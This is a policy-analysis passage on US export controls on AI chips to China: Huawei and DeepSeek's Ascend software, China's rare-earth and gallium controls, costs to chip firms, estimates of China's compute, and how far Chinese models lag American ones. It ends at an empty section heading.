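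DeepSeek has done much of this work in public. On 30 September 2026, it released Ascend versions of its kernels for matrix multiplication, attention (the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones) and communication between chips. It also added Ascend support to TileLang, a language in which programmers describe a calculation on blocks of data and a compiler produces the code for a particular chip. In December, it published the code it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

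According to *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026), Huawei needs DeepSeek to prove that its chips work because it has no leading AI developer of its own, and DeepSeek needs Huawei because it cannot buy enough computing power elsewhere. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2028, or even 2027.

Better software adds usable computing power without any new chips. If DeepSeek's kernels raised utilisation of Ascend chips from 30% to 40%, users would gain as much computing power as if Huawei had made a third more chips. Other Chinese companies can use the published code too. But TileLang also works on Nvidia's chips, so it makes returning to Nvidia easier.

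### Training on Chinese chips

Feng (2026) writes in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that Chinese chips have done well at inference but struggle with training. In August 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Ascend chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia for training.

Reliability is one reason training is harder than inference. Thousands of chips have to work together for weeks, and a single failure can stop them all until engineers reload a saved copy of the model. If each chip failed once in five years on average, a run on 10,000 chips would have a failure about every four hours. A chip failure during inference affects only the requests that chip was handling.

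In June 2026, the Shenzhen government announced that a Huawei-led team had used 1,000 Ascend 910Cs to post-train DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training adjusts an existing model and usually takes much less computing power than the initial training. The team updated all of the model's parameters, which is a serious test of the software. But 1,000 910Cs are equivalent to only about 800 H100s, far too few to train a leading model from scratch.

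DeepSeek's next model, V5, should be a better test. The company plans to train it on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to a *STAR Market Daily* report cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li (2026) writes in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* that the Ascend 950 would be the main training hardware. If DeepSeek trains V5 from scratch on these chips and the model is competitive, other Chinese developers will have much less reason to wait for Nvidia chips. For now, Nvidia dominates the training of China's best models, even though Chinese chips passed half of the market by July (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*).

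### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

China mines most of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, and refines more than 90% of them. It also produces nearly all of the world's gallium and most of its germanium. AI processors are mostly silicon, but data centres use gallium in power electronics and in the lasers of optical links, and germanium in optical fibre. Chipmakers use yttrium, a rare earth, to protect the inside of etching machines.

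On 3 December 2024, a day after the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025, it began requiring licences to export seven rare earths to any country.

The October 2025 rules went much further, adding five more rare earths and processing technology, and reaching goods made outside China, much as the American foreign direct product rule does. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain products, such as magnets, if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. The rules also covered certain goods made abroad with Chinese rare earth technology. Officials would have reviewed, case by case, exports used to make advanced chips.

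The provisions on foreign-made goods, due to start on 1 December 2025, never took effect because China suspended the October rules for a year after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea. The United States in turn suspended a new rule that extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed ones, so China had used its mineral controls to win a concession on export controls.

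Both of China's suspensions were due to end in November 2026, and Beijing extended each by two months:

| Controls | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use exports to US military users | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium | In force |
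| October 2025 rules on five more rare earths, technology and foreign-made goods | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The details come from Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), a state media report, and Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the two governments were still negotiating a lasting trade deal. China announced that it was extending the suspension of its gallium export controls on 24 November, five days after the US limits on chip rentals took effect. It therefore did not use gallium to retaliate against those limits, though the short extensions keep that option open.

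### How quickly each side can replace what it lacks

A restriction harms the buyer from when its stocks run out until it finds a substitute. The times for minerals in this table are rough estimates because no country has yet replaced Chinese supply on this scale.

| Restricted input | Shortage begins | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines for China | Gradually, as rivals' chips improve | Until after 2030 |
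| High-bandwidth memory for China | One to two years after the ban, because of stockpiles | Several years, already under way |
| Chinese rare earth magnets | Within weeks or months | Two to five years for refineries and magnet factories, often over ten for new mines |
| Chinese gallium and germanium | Within months | Two to four years |

China's rare earth controls disrupt industry faster than a ban on AI chips, because chips that are already installed keep running. Ford closed a Chicago car factory for a week in May 2025, less than two months after China first required licences for rare earth exports. This speed makes the mineral controls useful in negotiations.

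The American and allied controls are harder to escape than China's. Engineers outside China know how to refine gallium and rare earths but mostly lack plants that can compete with Chinese prices. A government can fix that with money, as the Pentagon began to do in July 2025 when it guaranteed a minimum price to the American rare earth producer MP Materials. Spending alone has not yet given China a working EUV industry. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes reports that Huawei has a prototype EUV machine and aims for volume production by 2027, years earlier than Epoch AI expects.

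Rare earth restrictions also hurt AI data centres less than they hurt makers of cars, robots and weapons, which need powerful magnets. Rhodium therefore sees them mainly as a threat to AI in physical devices. The restrictions could still protect China's access to chips if the threat of car factory closures persuades Washington to relax its export controls.

### Whether the controls caused the drive for self-sufficiency

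The Chinese government's ambition to build its own chip industry predates the export controls. China set up its first national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the October 2022 controls. In 2015, its Made in China 2025 plan set a target of making 70% of core components and materials at home by 2025. Critics of the controls often argue that they drove China to build its own chip industry. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, says the controls have "supercharged" a quest for self-sufficiency that it describes as decades old.

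The size of the national funds gives a rough test of how much the controls changed state spending:

| Fund | Year | Size (billion yuan) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2014 | 139 | |
| Second | 2019 | 204 | 47% |
| Third | 2024 | 344 | 69% |

If the third fund had been 47% larger than the second, matching the previous increase, it would have reached about 300 billion yuan. The actual fund was about 15% larger than that. Two earlier funds are weak evidence of a trend, and the second may have been a response to US restrictions on the Chinese telecommunications companies ZTE and Huawei in 2018 and 2019. The funds are only part of China's spending, which the Semiconductor Industry Association puts at well over $150 billion from 2014 through 2030. Still, the comparison suggests that most of the state's investment would have happened anyway.

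The controls had a much larger effect on private companies. After the state had funded China's chip industry for eight years, Nvidia still had about 95% of the Chinese market by Huang's account, because Chinese companies preferred its chips and could buy them. They turned to Huawei in large numbers only after Washington restricted Nvidia's best products. Huawei had similar reasons to replace American suppliers, and CSIS describes the company's plan to remove US components and chip design software from its supply chain.

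Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, told The Cipher Brief that the United States could not have kept China dependent on Western technology indefinitely, and that the controls buy time. Beijing's refusal of the H200 supports his first point, since the government kept pursuing self-sufficiency when better chips were available. But the controls contributed to that refusal by showing Beijing that the supply could stop. They also gave Chinese companies a strong commercial reason to help achieve self-sufficiency, which was already Beijing's goal.

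## Costs to the countries that impose the controls

When a Chinese company replaces Nvidia's chips with Huawei's, an American supplier loses a customer. Company accounts measure these lost sales fairly well, and economists have studied how earlier controls affected American suppliers' share prices, revenue and jobs. The effects on research, alliances and the risk of war could matter more, but they are much harder to measure.

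### Lost sales

*Segment Information*, a note to Nvidia's accounts, gives the company's revenue from customers with headquarters in China or Hong Kong:

| Fiscal year ending | Revenue from Chinese customers | Share of total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $12.3 billion | 20% |
| January 2025 | $25.0 billion | 19% |
| January 2026 | $19.7 billion | 9% |

These figures cover all of Nvidia's products, including chips that Chinese companies bought for data centres abroad. If Chinese customers had still provided 19% of revenue in the last of these years, and sales to everyone else had been the same, Nvidia's revenue would have been about $27 billion higher. That probably overstates the loss from the year's new restrictions, because Nvidia was short of chips and could sell other customers some of the chips that Chinese companies would have bought.

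The H20 was different, because it had few buyers outside China. Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion in the quarter when the licence requirement began, and said it could not ship another $2.5 billion worth. The requirement therefore interrupted a business worth about $7 billion a quarter, on top of the $4.5 billion write-down. The licences Washington granted in August 2025 brought in only about $60 million, according to *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* in Nvidia's annual report.

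Even so, Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, about twice that of a year earlier. Licensed sales to China made up about 2% of the total. The company forecast $130 billion for the next quarter, assuming no revenue from data centre computing in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a digest of the company's filing.

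AMD took a charge of about $800 million on its MI308 chip in 2025 and expected the licence requirement to cost it $1.5 billion in sales that year, or about 4% of its total revenue. It recovered part of this by selling about $390 million worth of MI308s to China in the fourth quarter.

Makers of chipmaking equipment depend more on China. In October 2022, Lam Research predicted that the new controls would reduce its 2023 revenue by $2 billion to $2.5 billion. But Chinese factories then bought large amounts of equipment that the rules still allowed, partly to stockpile it. China's share of Applied Materials' revenue rose from 28% in fiscal 2022 to 37% in 2024, then fell to 30% in 2025.

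These companies may lose more later, as Chinese toolmakers improve. R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, reports that Chinese-made tools made up 35% of the equipment China used in 2025, up from 25% in 2024. It argues that the controls caused this increase, although Beijing was already funding domestic toolmakers.

### The New York Fed study

Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) measured how BIS restrictions on Chinese customers affected their American suppliers in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They matched the dates on which BIS added Chinese organisations to the Entity List and two similar lists with a database of suppliers and customers.

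The share-price analysis covered 250 events between 2010 and 2022 that affected 156 suppliers. It compared each supplier's returns around the announcement with those a standard model predicted. The analysis of revenue and jobs compared suppliers with companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers, from three years before the restriction to three years after it.

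| Outcome for American suppliers | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Share price after 20 days | −2.5% |
| Revenue | −8.6% |
| Employment | −6.6% |
| Operating profit | Down by a quarter of its average |
| Capital investment | No significant change |
| Number of American customers | No significant change |

The fall in share prices reduced the average supplier's market value by $857 million, for a total loss of about $130 billion. Suppliers did not replace their lost customers within three years, either at home or in allied countries. Banks also lent them less and charged them more.

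Suppliers withdrew further than the law required. They ended 50 to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any control list, and formed 60 to 68% fewer new ones. Liberty Street Economics' *The Anatomy of Export Controls* (2024), the researchers' own summary, suggests that suppliers had become more aware of political risk or feared that these customers would pass goods to companies on a control list. The Chinese companies that were on a list found new suppliers in China.

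The $130 billion is a one-off fall in market value, which reflects investors' expectations of future profits, so it should not be added to yearly lost sales. The study covers restrictions on named customers, mostly from before the AI boom, and not performance limits on chips. The suppliers it examined struggled to find new customers, whereas Nvidia had more orders than it could fill. The study is therefore a better guide to the costs for ordinary chip and equipment companies than for Nvidia.

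*CTRL+EXP+DEL* (Basker and Kamal, 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, suggests that these losses are not limited to controls on China. It examined US restrictions on exports to Russia imposed in 2014. Affected American companies also exported less of other products and less to other countries, and their average payroll fell. The paper also found that the share of US exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024, so more companies now face such costs.

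### Lost research funding

Chip companies pay for research out of their sales, so lost sales could slow American innovation. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, models a complete ban on American chip sales to China. American chipmakers would lose $77 billion in revenue at first and cut research spending by 24%, or $14 billion, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Semiconductor Export Controls*. Such a ban would go far beyond the existing controls on AI chips.

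CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* (2024) found no harm to innovation from the controls. It covered 30 firms but appeared only two years after the October 2022 rules, which is early to look for effects on research.

Nvidia's accounts give little support to the argument that losing Chinese sales reduces its research spending. Based on percentages in its annual report, research spending rose from about $12.9 billion to $18.6 billion in fiscal 2026, while revenue from Chinese customers fell by 21%. In the quarter ending October 2026, Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, more than it had earned from Chinese customers in its best full year. A company with that much spare cash does not need Chinese sales to pay for research, though smaller chip companies with fewer customers might.

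### Whether to sell weaker chips to China

Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI in 2025, have all argued for selling China chips that are good but not the best. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Developers who can buy Nvidia chips keep writing software for Nvidia's CUDA platform, and Huawei loses customers it needs in order to improve. ITIF's *Export Controls Shrink Global Markets US Semiconductors Need to Survive* (2023) argues that because chipmakers have high fixed costs, Chinese companies that gain sales can lower their prices and compete better everywhere.

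Opponents include Senator Jim Banks, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who made the case in a December 2025 article for the Council on Foreign Relations. They argue that computing power is scarce in both the United States and China. Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so an imported chip adds to China's supply without displacing a Chinese one. American buyers are also short of chips. Huang said in November 2025 that "cloud GPUs are sold out" (Nvidia, 2025).

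The disagreement over computing power comes down to one number:

*Net gain to China* = *H* × (1 − *d*)

- *H* is the computing power of the imported chips.
- *d* is the amount of Chinese-made computing power that each imported unit displaces.

Imports add their full computing power if *d* is 0 and none if *d* is 1, in which case China also becomes more dependent on American suppliers. In 2026, *d* is probably close to 0 because memory limits Huawei's output more than a lack of orders does. It could rise later if Huawei can make more chips than it can sell, or if investors fund fewer factories because they expect American competition.

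The H200 offers a test of both positions:

| Question | Evidence that would favour sales | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Do H200s displace Chinese chips? | Unsold Huawei chips or falling prices | H200 server prices tripled in a year, a sign of unmet demand |
| Do sales keep developers on CUDA? | Companies with H200s do less work on Chinese chips | DeepSeek released Ascend software weeks after the first H200 deliveries |
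| Do exports leave American buyers unaffected? | No longer waits or higher prices in the United States | Few deliveries so far, so little evidence |

The evidence supports the opponents on displacement, particularly because Beijing has approved H200s only where a Chinese chip would be inadequate. The evidence on software is weaker, because deliveries were small and DeepSeek may not have received any. A better test would compare the large internet companies that each received about 10,000 H200s with similar companies that received none. If the first group moved less of its software to Huawei's chips over the next year or two, that would be good evidence for Lutnick's argument.

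Beijing's rejection of American chips is a more basic problem for that argument. Sacks said in December 2025 that China was rejecting the H200 because it wanted semiconductor independence. If the Chinese government limits imports whenever they threaten Huawei, American sales cannot do Huawei much harm.

Better public data would help in assessing these costs. A House bill, the *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026* (congress.wiki, 2026), would give the State Department 360 days to publish a quantitative assessment of how the controls have affected American competitiveness and China's military, industry and AI. Companies object to such reports partly because publishing them could reveal commercial secrets.

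### Serving American buyers first

The GAIN AI Act, which Congress dropped from the defence bill in 2025, would have addressed the shortage by requiring sellers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China or another country under a US arms embargo. Sellers would also have had to certify that they had no backlog of American orders and were not giving the foreign buyer a better price. Microsoft supported the bill. Nvidia opposed it and denied that its sales abroad deprived American customers of chips. Both had a commercial interest, since Microsoft buys chips and Nvidia sells them.

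Offering Americans the finished chips would not fully solve the problem. An American cloud company waiting for a newer chip, such as the B300, may not want an H200, but both chips need high-bandwidth memory. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of it and a B300 has 288, so the memory in 100,000 H200s would be enough for about 49,000 B300s, which have the computing power of about 110,000 H100s. While memory is the bottleneck, each H200 for China could deprive other buyers of roughly as much computing power as China gains, even if no American wanted the H200. The January 2026 rule on H200 exports addresses this better because it also takes factory capacity into account.

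### Costs to allied companies

Companies in allied countries at first gained from American controls. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study from the European Commission's research centre, found that US measures reduced American chip exports to China and increased exports of chipmaking equipment from the European Union, Japan and Singapore. Crosignani and colleagues found that non-American suppliers of the restricted Chinese companies earned more revenue.

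When allied governments match American controls, their companies lose the sales they gained while American competitors faced tighter limits. American and allied interests therefore conflict. Applied Materials wants ASML and Tokyo Electron to face the same limits it does, but the Dutch and Japanese governments would have to give up lawful sales by their companies. The MATCH Act would impose the limits on allied companies if negotiation failed.

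South Korean companies face a different problem because they own large memory factories in China. In August 2025, Washington announced that it would withdraw the standing permission that let Samsung and SK Hynix equip those factories. It later gave them approvals for 2026 only. A chip factory takes years to pay for itself, so having to renew a permit every year makes investing in the Chinese factories riskier.

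### The cost of frequent rule changes

Companies can adapt to a strict rule more easily than to one that keeps changing. According to Nvidia's annual report, manufacturing sometimes takes more than twelve months, and the company may place orders it cannot cancel. Yet the H20's legal status changed twice within about four months. Much of Nvidia's $4.5 billion write-down therefore came from changing the rules after the company had designed a chip to comply with them. Restricting memory bandwidth from the start would have cost Nvidia sales but avoided most of that loss.

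Similarly, Applied Materials told investors in October 2025 that new restrictions on companies owned by firms on the US Entity List would reduce its fiscal 2026 revenue by about $600 million. The government suspended the rule the following month. Reversals also give foreign buyers a reason to look for other suppliers, even when American chips are available.

Keeping the rules stable would also have drawbacks. Stable chip limits would have left the A800 and H800 unrestricted, and long notice periods let buyers stockpile. Publishing a schedule for reviewing the limits would reduce some of the uncertainty while leaving governments free to change them.

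### Time for safety work and leverage for agreements

In an April 2025 essay, Amodei argued that export controls could make AI development safer by giving democracies a lead over China, part of which they could use to learn how AI models work before building the most powerful ones. His company, Anthropic, competes with Chinese developers, so it also has a commercial interest in the controls.

This argument holds only if American companies use the extra time for safety. A lead over DeepSeek does not give Anthropic a lead over OpenAI or Google, and any of them may fear that the others will overtake it if it slows down. The controls can let the United States as a whole slow down without losing its lead, but getting the companies to slow down would still require regulation or an agreement among them.

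*Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay Amodei published in October 2024, also describes a diplomatic use for the controls. Democracies would limit rivals' access to chips, then offer them a share of AI's benefits if they stopped competing for military advantage. China offered concessions on minerals in 2025 in exchange for looser export rules, so the controls do give Washington something to trade. But that exchange concerned commerce, and any controls given up for minerals can't also be traded for a safety agreement.

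### Rivalry and cooperation

Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive, and Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, argued in *MIT Technology Review* in January 2025 that neither the United States nor China can win an AI arms race. They say the controls deepen distrust and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on AI's dangers. If Chinese leaders believe that Washington wants to hold back their whole economy, they may see proposals for inspections or limits on AI training as another way to do so.

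Experience supports this only in part. At the first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese side objected to American technology restrictions. But six months later, when the controls had been in force for two years, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The controls therefore do not rule out narrow agreements, though an agreement to limit AI training would need far more trust.

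Controls could also speed up Chinese AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings article arguing that the controls force Chinese engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. That has probably happened, but many Chinese developers publish their methods, so American companies can apply them with many more chips. The paper also cites a review that found no "substantial evidence" that Cold War export controls greatly affected Soviet technology. The comparison is loose, because the Soviet Union depended less on Western suppliers for its computers than China's AI developers have depended on Nvidia.

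### Taiwan

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued in early 2025 that cutting China off from Taiwanese chips makes war more likely. If China relies on TSMC's factories, it has a reason to keep them running. If only the United States benefits from them, China would lose less from their destruction and could gain an advantage. He therefore proposed allowing chip sales to China while tightening controls on chipmaking equipment.

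Nvidia relies on TSMC for nearly all of its AI chips, while Huawei relies increasingly on SMIC in mainland China. A war that stopped production in Taiwan would therefore remove most of the world's new AI computing power but leave much of China's small domestic supply in place, at least until SMIC ran out of foreign parts and materials. China would also suffer, because its phone makers and other companies still buy from TSMC.

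David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations (not the former White House adviser) argued in 2023 that China's reliance on Taiwanese chips would not determine whether it attacked Taiwan, and that its leaders would give more weight to the island's political status and their chances of winning. The controls could reduce those chances by limiting the Chinese military's computing power, which was one of the controls' original aims. If Sacks is right, selling H200s to China would add little deterrence, and any military benefit to China would be a reason not to sell them.

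## Measured effects on computing power and AI capability

The United States imposed the export controls to limit China's computing power and thereby the AI that China can build and run. Analysts can estimate China's compute from company accounts, customs data and court records, and they can use benchmarks to judge roughly how far Chinese models trail American ones. It is much harder to tell how much of the gap in compute or capability the controls caused.

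### China's computing power by source

In April 2026, ChinaTalk added up the chips that Chinese companies had bought, smuggled, made or rented, mostly by the end of 2025. The total was about 2.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Source | Estimate (H100e) | Range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
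| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |

A third of the legal imports were A800s and H800s, which Nvidia could sell without a licence for only about a year. H20s made up almost half. Huawei's Ascend chips account for 78% of the Chinese-made total. That total overstates China's own production, since TSMC made many of the processor dies and Samsung much of the memory. It is also unclear how much of their rated speed these chips deliver in practice.

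The figures for smuggled and rented chips are the least reliable. Epoch AI's later estimate of smuggling, 660,000 H100e, would raise the total to about 3 million. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates rented compute at between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The lower figure is more likely, according to the article, but nobody outside the cloud companies can rule out a much higher one.

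Chinese official figures provide a rough check on estimates of the number of chips in the country. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites a total of 788 quintillion 16-bit operations per second in June 2025, equal to about 800,000 H100s. A reader of the ChinaTalk article cited a government speech that put the total at 1,590 quintillion for the end of the year. If this figure also refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million excluding rentals. However, the research firm IDC had expected only 1,037 quintillion by then, so the two official figures may not measure the same thing.

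### An estimate from demand

A second ChinaTalk analyst worked separately and started from the tasks that Chinese AI systems perform:

1. Inference for all users takes about 237,000 H100e running continuously. Business customers are the largest category, at about 50,000.
2. Chips that serve users are busy about 55% of the time, so inference needs 431,000 H100e.
3. Training takes 298 million H100e-hours a year, which implies a pool of about 128,000 H100e.
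4. These two pools, about 558,000 H100e together, are 20% of the chips China owns or rents. The rest are in transit, in reserve or waiting for work.

558,000 / 0.2 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

This estimate is much weaker evidence than the count of chips. Its match with the first estimate means less than it appears to, because the result depends almost entirely on the 20% figure, which comes from conversations and commonly proposed ranges. Using 10% would give 5.6 million, and 30% would give 1.9 million. The method also seems to count idle time twice, since the second and third steps already allow for it. The compute in actual use averages only about 270,000 H100e, and dividing that by 20% gives 1.4 million.

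The analyst estimates that all Chinese developers together used 298 million H100e-hours for training in a year. At 40% utilisation, that is about 4 × 10²⁶ operations, slightly less than Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4 alone. The analyst extrapolated from one disclosed DeepSeek training run, so the total could easily be too low.

### China's share of the world total

By Epoch AI's count, the leading chip designers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents in total. China therefore had access to about 14% of the world's AI compute, or 9% excluding rented chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 10% of the compute added since 2022 ended up in China and 72% in the United States. These figures agree well, but they are not independent because ChinaTalk took many of its inputs from Epoch AI.

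China's share of AI computing power probably fell in 2026. Nvidia's expected output for the year, 23 million H100 equivalents (H100e), exceeds all previous sales by the leading designers combined. To keep its share at 9%, even counting only Nvidia's output, China would have had to add about 2 million H100e at home, more than twice what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make.

Early in 2026, Grunewald forecast that China would acquire the equivalent of 320,000 Nvidia B300s that year, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. At about 2.3 H100s per B300, 320,000 B300s is roughly 730,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Grunewald expected about 60% of this to come from legally imported H200s, 25% from Huawei, and the rest from smuggling and Ascend chips made illegally abroad. Beijing then kept most H200s out of the mainland, while Huawei's expected output of 880,000 H100e is almost five times what the forecast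 implied. These errors partly cancel out in the total, but China's new compute came from different sources than Grunewald expected.

The decision on H200 exports still matters more for China's future compute than any other single decision. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would have given it more compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

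### Scattered chips and large clusters

China's compute is spread thinly, which national totals do not show. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. The campus is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Cottier and Bye expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. One estimate cited in Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* suggests that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry.

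ChinaTalk illustrates the limits of H100 equivalents (H100e) as a measure with two imaginary countries that have 2 million H100e each. The first has 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the newest, in a few tightly connected data centres. The second has about 7 million chips, mostly old or weak. Only the first can train the next generation of frontier models. Each of the second country's chips holds less of a model, so they have to exchange data more often over links that are much slower than memory. Newer chips can also do 4-bit arithmetic at about twice their 8-bit speed, which H100e does not count.

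### How far Chinese models lag

Researchers usually measure a model's lag by finding when a leading model first reached the same score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier.

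Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index, on which every leading model since 2023 has been American. It has published separate figures for how far Chinese models and open-weight models lag, including an October 2025 average and an average for the first months of 2026.

Other tests cover particular skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measures hacking ability, as does *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of spatial reasoning in which models interpret photos of half-built IKEA furniture. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on eight private benchmarks, whose questions are secret, with results on nine public ones.

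| Measure | Date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, general index (Raschka) | December 2026 | 3 |
| Open-weight models, general index (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | 3 on average |
| Open-weight models, general index (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 on average |
| Chinese models, general index (Epoch AI) | Since 2023 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Hacking (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
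| Hacking (Barry) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| Spatial reasoning (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | Undated | 4 to 6 |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | Undated | 8 to 10 |

### Why the measures differ

Some of the differences come from timing. A lag grows by a day each day until the follower releases a better model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later. A long-run average includes early periods when Chinese developers were much further behind.

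American companies such as Meta and OpenAI have released open-weight models, and some Chinese companies keep their best models closed, so open-weight models and Chinese models are different groups. The distinction matters less now that Chinese developers lead in open-weight models. In December, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The choice of test probably matters most. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, for public benchmarks but not for questions they have never seen. This would explain why the lag on private benchmarks is about four months longer. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found Z.AI's GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. But one commenter in *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, a forum thread about CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek,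 pointed out that nobody outside the US government can run some of the benchmarks.

A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. During the four-month lag of early 2026, the gap on Epoch AI's index was about 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. All these comparisons use released models, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones.

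In late 2026, Chinese models lagged US models by roughly three to four months on general benchmarks and six to eight months on harder or less familiar tasks. The newest result falls between these ranges. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found in December that the Chinese model, first released in October, could hack simulated networks about as well as an Anthropic model from June.

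### From a compute deficit to a time lag

Suppose that the compute used to train frontier models grows by a factor of *g* each year, and that a follower has 1/*R* as much compute as the leader. The follower reaches the leader's present level once its compute has grown *R*-fold. If both grow at the same rate, that takes *t* years:

*g*ᵗ = *R*, so *t* = ln *R* / ln *g*

The United States has 72% of about 20 million H100e, or 14.4 million, and China has about 1.8 million at home, so *R* is about 8. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year:

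*t* = ln 8 / ln 5 ≈ 1.3 years

*Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) finds that the world's total AI compute has grown more slowly, by a factor of about 3.3 a year. If training runs slowed to that rate, the same deficit would amount to a lag of 1.7 years. Both results are far longer than the lags researchers observe.

The formula leaves out better methods, which reduce the compute needed for a given result. If they reduce it by a factor of *h* each year, and the follower can use them at once, the lag becomes:

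*t* = ln *R* / (ln *g* + ln *h*)

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) that better algorithms contributed about as much as extra compute to progress in image recognition. If the same is true here, *h* is also 5, and the lag falls to 0.65 years, or about eight months. That is close to Epoch AI's long-run average for Chinese models, but the inputs are so rough that the match may be a coincidence.

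Published research lets followers use new methods quickly. If Chinese developers learned of each improvement six months late, the lag in this example would grow by three months. American companies now publish less about their best models than they used to, but Chinese developers share a lot with one another, and engineers can often work out what hasn't been disclosed.

Distillation also shortens the lag, but how much is disputed. 佘 (2026) argues in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Kimi K3.1 Pro's progress counts against the view that Chinese developers merely copy, because it came after American companies had strengthened their safeguards. Moonshot credits new designs, such as a more efficient attention mechanism, for its previous model, K3. But one strong model does not show how much faster Moonshot would have progressed with freer access to American models.

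The lag could be shorter or longer depending on how concentrated each country's compute is. A country that puts an unusually large share of its compute into one training run can compete with a rival that has more compute overall. If China's best developer used twice as large a share as its American counterpart, *R* would fall from 8 to 4 and the lag from eight months to five. But Chinese compute is scattered, and if the ratio between the Horinger campus and Colossus 2 is a better guide, *R* is about 14 and the lag is ten months.

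Individual models can differ widely from these averages. According to estimates in Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5 used about 1/86 as much training compute as Grok 4 and scored slightly higher less than seven months later. The formula with better methods would predict a lag of about 17 months. But GPT-5 also outscored Grok 4 with about an eighth as much compute, so Grok 4's training may have been inefficient. Epoch AI calls its compute estimates for both American models speculative.

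### What DeepSeek's results showed

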